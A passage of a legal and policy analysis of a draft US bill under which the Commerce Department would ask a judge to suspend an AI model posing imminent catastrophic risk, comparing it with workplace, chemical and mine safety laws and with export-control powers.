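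Going to a judge first may also have a constitutional advantage. American courts are suspicious of government orders that stop speech in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that film censors had to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Whether a model or its output counts as speech is disputed, but if it does, an order approved by a judge would be easier to defend than one from an official acting alone. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has examined the free speech implications of the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

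### The harm that an order would cause

The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider how leaving the model available would harm the public.

In an ordinary case, a party that wants a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without one, and the judge weighs that harm against the harm an injunction would do to the other side. A judge would probably do the same under the draft, because American courts usually keep their traditional discretion over injunctions unless Congress clearly takes it away. The judge would already have found an imminent risk of a catastrophe before weighing these harms.

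Calvin is still right that the wording favors the developer. The developer's lawyers could argue that Congress listed the harms it wanted judges to weigh and deliberately left out those on the other side. Anthropic could remove that argument by adding one sentence to the bill.

The omission could decide a close case. Preventing the 100 expected deaths in Case B, where the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, is worth $1.42 billion at the Department of Transportation's rate. Suppose a 45-day suspension would remove the risk but cost the developer and its customers $2 billion. A judge who weighed both sides in money would refuse the order. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 500, the expected loss would be $2.84 billion and the order would be worth its cost. A judge who considered only the harms listed in the draft would count the same $2 billion against the order in both cases. Few judges would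 rely on a calculation like this, but they would have to compare these harms somehow.

The calculation also shows why a court can fairly consider the harm that blocking a model would do. Hospitals and software companies may depend on the model, and some of its users may be defending networks against attack.

But this factor would make the most popular models the hardest to block, even though criminals can reach them most easily. The balance would favor the government more before release, when no customers depend on the model, but that is also when officials would find it hardest to show that anyone was about to use the model in an attack.

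### The comparison with workplace and chemical dangers

Cimino made the comparison with urgent workplace and chemical risks in response to critics who thought the burden of proof on Commerce was too high. He added that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" before they halt a model.

The closest laws are section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which covers workplaces, and section 7 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers chemicals. Both send the government to a federal judge. They otherwise differ a good deal from the draft as the press has described it:

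| | Workplace law, section 13 | Chemical law, section 7 | Draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death or serious physical harm | Serious or widespread injury to health or the environment | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Minimum number of victims | None | None | 51, unless the damage is large enough |
| Meaning of "imminent" | Immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove the danger | Before a final regulation could protect people | No definition reported |
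| Cost of the order | Not mentioned | Excluded when judging whether the risk is unreasonable | Judge must consider the harm to the developer, users and public |
| Order before the other side is heard | Yes, for up to five days | Possible under general court rules | None reported |
| Remedies short of a shutdown | Yes | Yes, including warnings and recalls | None reported |

Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act can apply when only one worker is in danger, such as in a trench that is about to collapse. The inspector cannot close the site, but the Labor Department can ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, and the judge can sign it the same day without hearing from the employer. If the labor secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, an employee who might be hurt can sue to make the secretary do so.

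Mowshowitz argues that section 13 therefore supports Anthropic's critics. He calls it a plan to "take it down and we argue about it later", with the judge there only for show. This slightly overstates the case, since the government must still persuade the judge before anything stops. But he is right that the judge can rule before hearing from the employer, and reports on the draft describe nothing similar for AI developers.

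The chemical law is even less helpful to Cimino on timing. Under section 7, a risk is imminent if the injury is likely to happen before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could finish a regulation to prevent it. The agency may need a year to select a chemical for review, three years to evaluate it and two more to write the rule, so an injury several years away can count as imminent. A judge who applied that definition to AI would easily find a risk imminent even if a terrorist group needed eight months to grow a virus.

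Section 7 is stricter about probability, because the injury must be "likely". A 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic would probably not meet that standard, however many people the pandemic might kill. Copying the chemical law would help the government with slow threats but not with improbable ones.

The two laws also differ from the draft on cost. In 2016 Congress amended section 7 so that the risk is judged without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk. The amended section also refers to the unreasonable risk "as identified by the Administrator" of the EPA, which arguably gives the agency's view more weight than Commerce's would have under the draft.

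Remedies may matter just as much. A judge can order an employer to shore up a trench, or a manufacturer to warn its customers. Suppose a better filter would stop a model from helping with viruses, but the developer refuses to install it. Under the draft, the developer could argue that the judge cannot suspend the model because the filter is an alternative. The danger would then remain unless the judge could order the developer to install the filter. A judge might well decide that a precaution the developer refuses to take is not an alternative, but a clearer text would settle the question.

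The comparison supports the main feature of Anthropic's design, which is that officials must persuade a judge before they can block a model. Congress has twice set the same requirement for stopping an urgent danger, and few people call those laws a license to kill workers. But under the federal mine safety law of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order miners out at once, and the mine's operator can challenge the order afterwards.

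Whether AI is more like a mine or an ordinary workplace depends partly on how the developer releases the model. If the developer is about to publish the model's weights, even a few days' delay could make a later court victory worthless. If it keeps the model on its own servers, a short delay is less likely to have that effect, while a mistaken shutdown could disrupt millions of users.

### How quickly a judge could act

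How quickly a model could be blocked under the draft would depend heavily on whether a judge could stop it while the case was pending. Federal court rules generally allow a temporary restraining order of up to 14 days without notice to the other side, and a judge can extend it once for the same period. The Commerce Department could request such an order on the day it filed its petition.

The developer's lawyers could respond that Commerce must first satisfy every condition in the draft, because a temporary order also suspends the model. If the judge agreed, Commerce would have to prove nearly its whole case on the first day, whereas under the ordinary rules it might get a few days' protection with much less evidence.

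The temporary restrictions that Anthropic's June framework listed as an option would solve this, because they would start before a ruling and end after a set period unless a court upheld them. Mowshowitz wants something similar, a formal way to take a model down first and then let the company challenge the decision quickly.

Anthropic seems to have privately resisted broader powers before the leak. In July, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had held up the senators' AI bill. According to Punchbowl's sources, the company objected to giving Commerce "an ongoing injunction power" but also pushed for public disclosure of risks. The account is secondhand and does not explain the phrase. It could mean orders with no end date, and the draft's initial 45-day limit would then be consistent with the objection.

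### Whether officials could avoid the court

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in* concluded that the draft would in effect make Commerce the only agency able to stop an AI model. This follows because the draft reportedly bars other federal bodies from ordering suspensions. But Cimino wrote that national security powers and export controls would remain.

The two statements are probably compatible for export controls, because Commerce runs the controls on most commercial technology. The department could also argue that an export control is not a suspension, since its June directive formally applied only to foreign nationals.

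Cimino's claim is harder to accept for security powers that belong to other departments. Some would survive because they do not suspend a model. The Pentagon, for example, could still refuse to buy Claude while others kept using it. But the draft reportedly forbids other departments from suspending a model, so the Department of Homeland Security could not order a developer to switch one off during a cyberattack. Cimino could be right only if the draft contained an exception for national security, or if judges read the ban as covering only suspensions for catastrophic risk. Even under that reading, the ban would still block the order if the cyberattack threatened more than 50 people.

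It is also unclear whether a ban on agencies and officers would bind the president directly. The Supreme Court has declined to treat the president as an "agency" under a general law that did not mention the president. The ban would still bind the officials who had to carry out the president's order. The FRONTIER Act avoids this question by naming the president.

If export controls remain in place, officials could choose between petitioning a judge and issuing an export control directive without a hearing. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the law that normally governs court review of agency actions, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. An official who wanted to punish a developer would choose the directive, and an official acting in good faith might also choose it to save time.

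The existing system is difficult for outsiders to check. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as de facto licensing under a framework the administration had not published, and said it was unclear even which models the system covered. A demanding court procedure would do little to change this if officials could keep using the existing system.

An easier test could protect Anthropic more if officials could not avoid it. Congress might let a judge block a model for a few days on weaker evidence, while forbidding Commerce to use export controls to cut off American users. This would give the government a faster legal route and make a repeat of the June shutdown less likely.

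### How much the procedure adds to the figures

Commerce would have to win on at least five points: the size of the harm, its cause, whether the risk was foreseeable and material, whether it was imminent, and whether any alternative could prevent the harm. If it had an 80% chance of winning on each point, independently of the others, its chance of winning on all five would be about 33% (0.8⁵).

| Change to the draft | Chance that Commerce wins |
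|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Lower figures raise the chance on size from 80% to 90% | 37% |
| No need to show that the risk is imminent | 41% |
| No need to show either imminence or the lack of an alternative | 51% |

These percentages are invented, and the five points are not independent, since a judge who believes the government's experts on one will tend to believe them on the others. The real differences would probably be smaller. The order of the results is more reliable than the amounts. When the harm is already likely to be large enough, lowering the death and dollar thresholds helps the government less than removing another condition.

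The table also leaves out the balancing of harms and the chance that Commerce never brings the case. If Commerce relied on evaluators for its evidence and they reported only half of the dangerous models, the 33% figure for dangerous models would fall to about 16%.

Different factors would matter most for a harm close to the threshold. In Case A, Commerce would lose because the 40 near-certain hospital deaths fall short of 50, and no change to the procedure would help. The outcome for a model that could help cause a pandemic would depend almost entirely on the evaluator, the judge and the meaning of "imminent".
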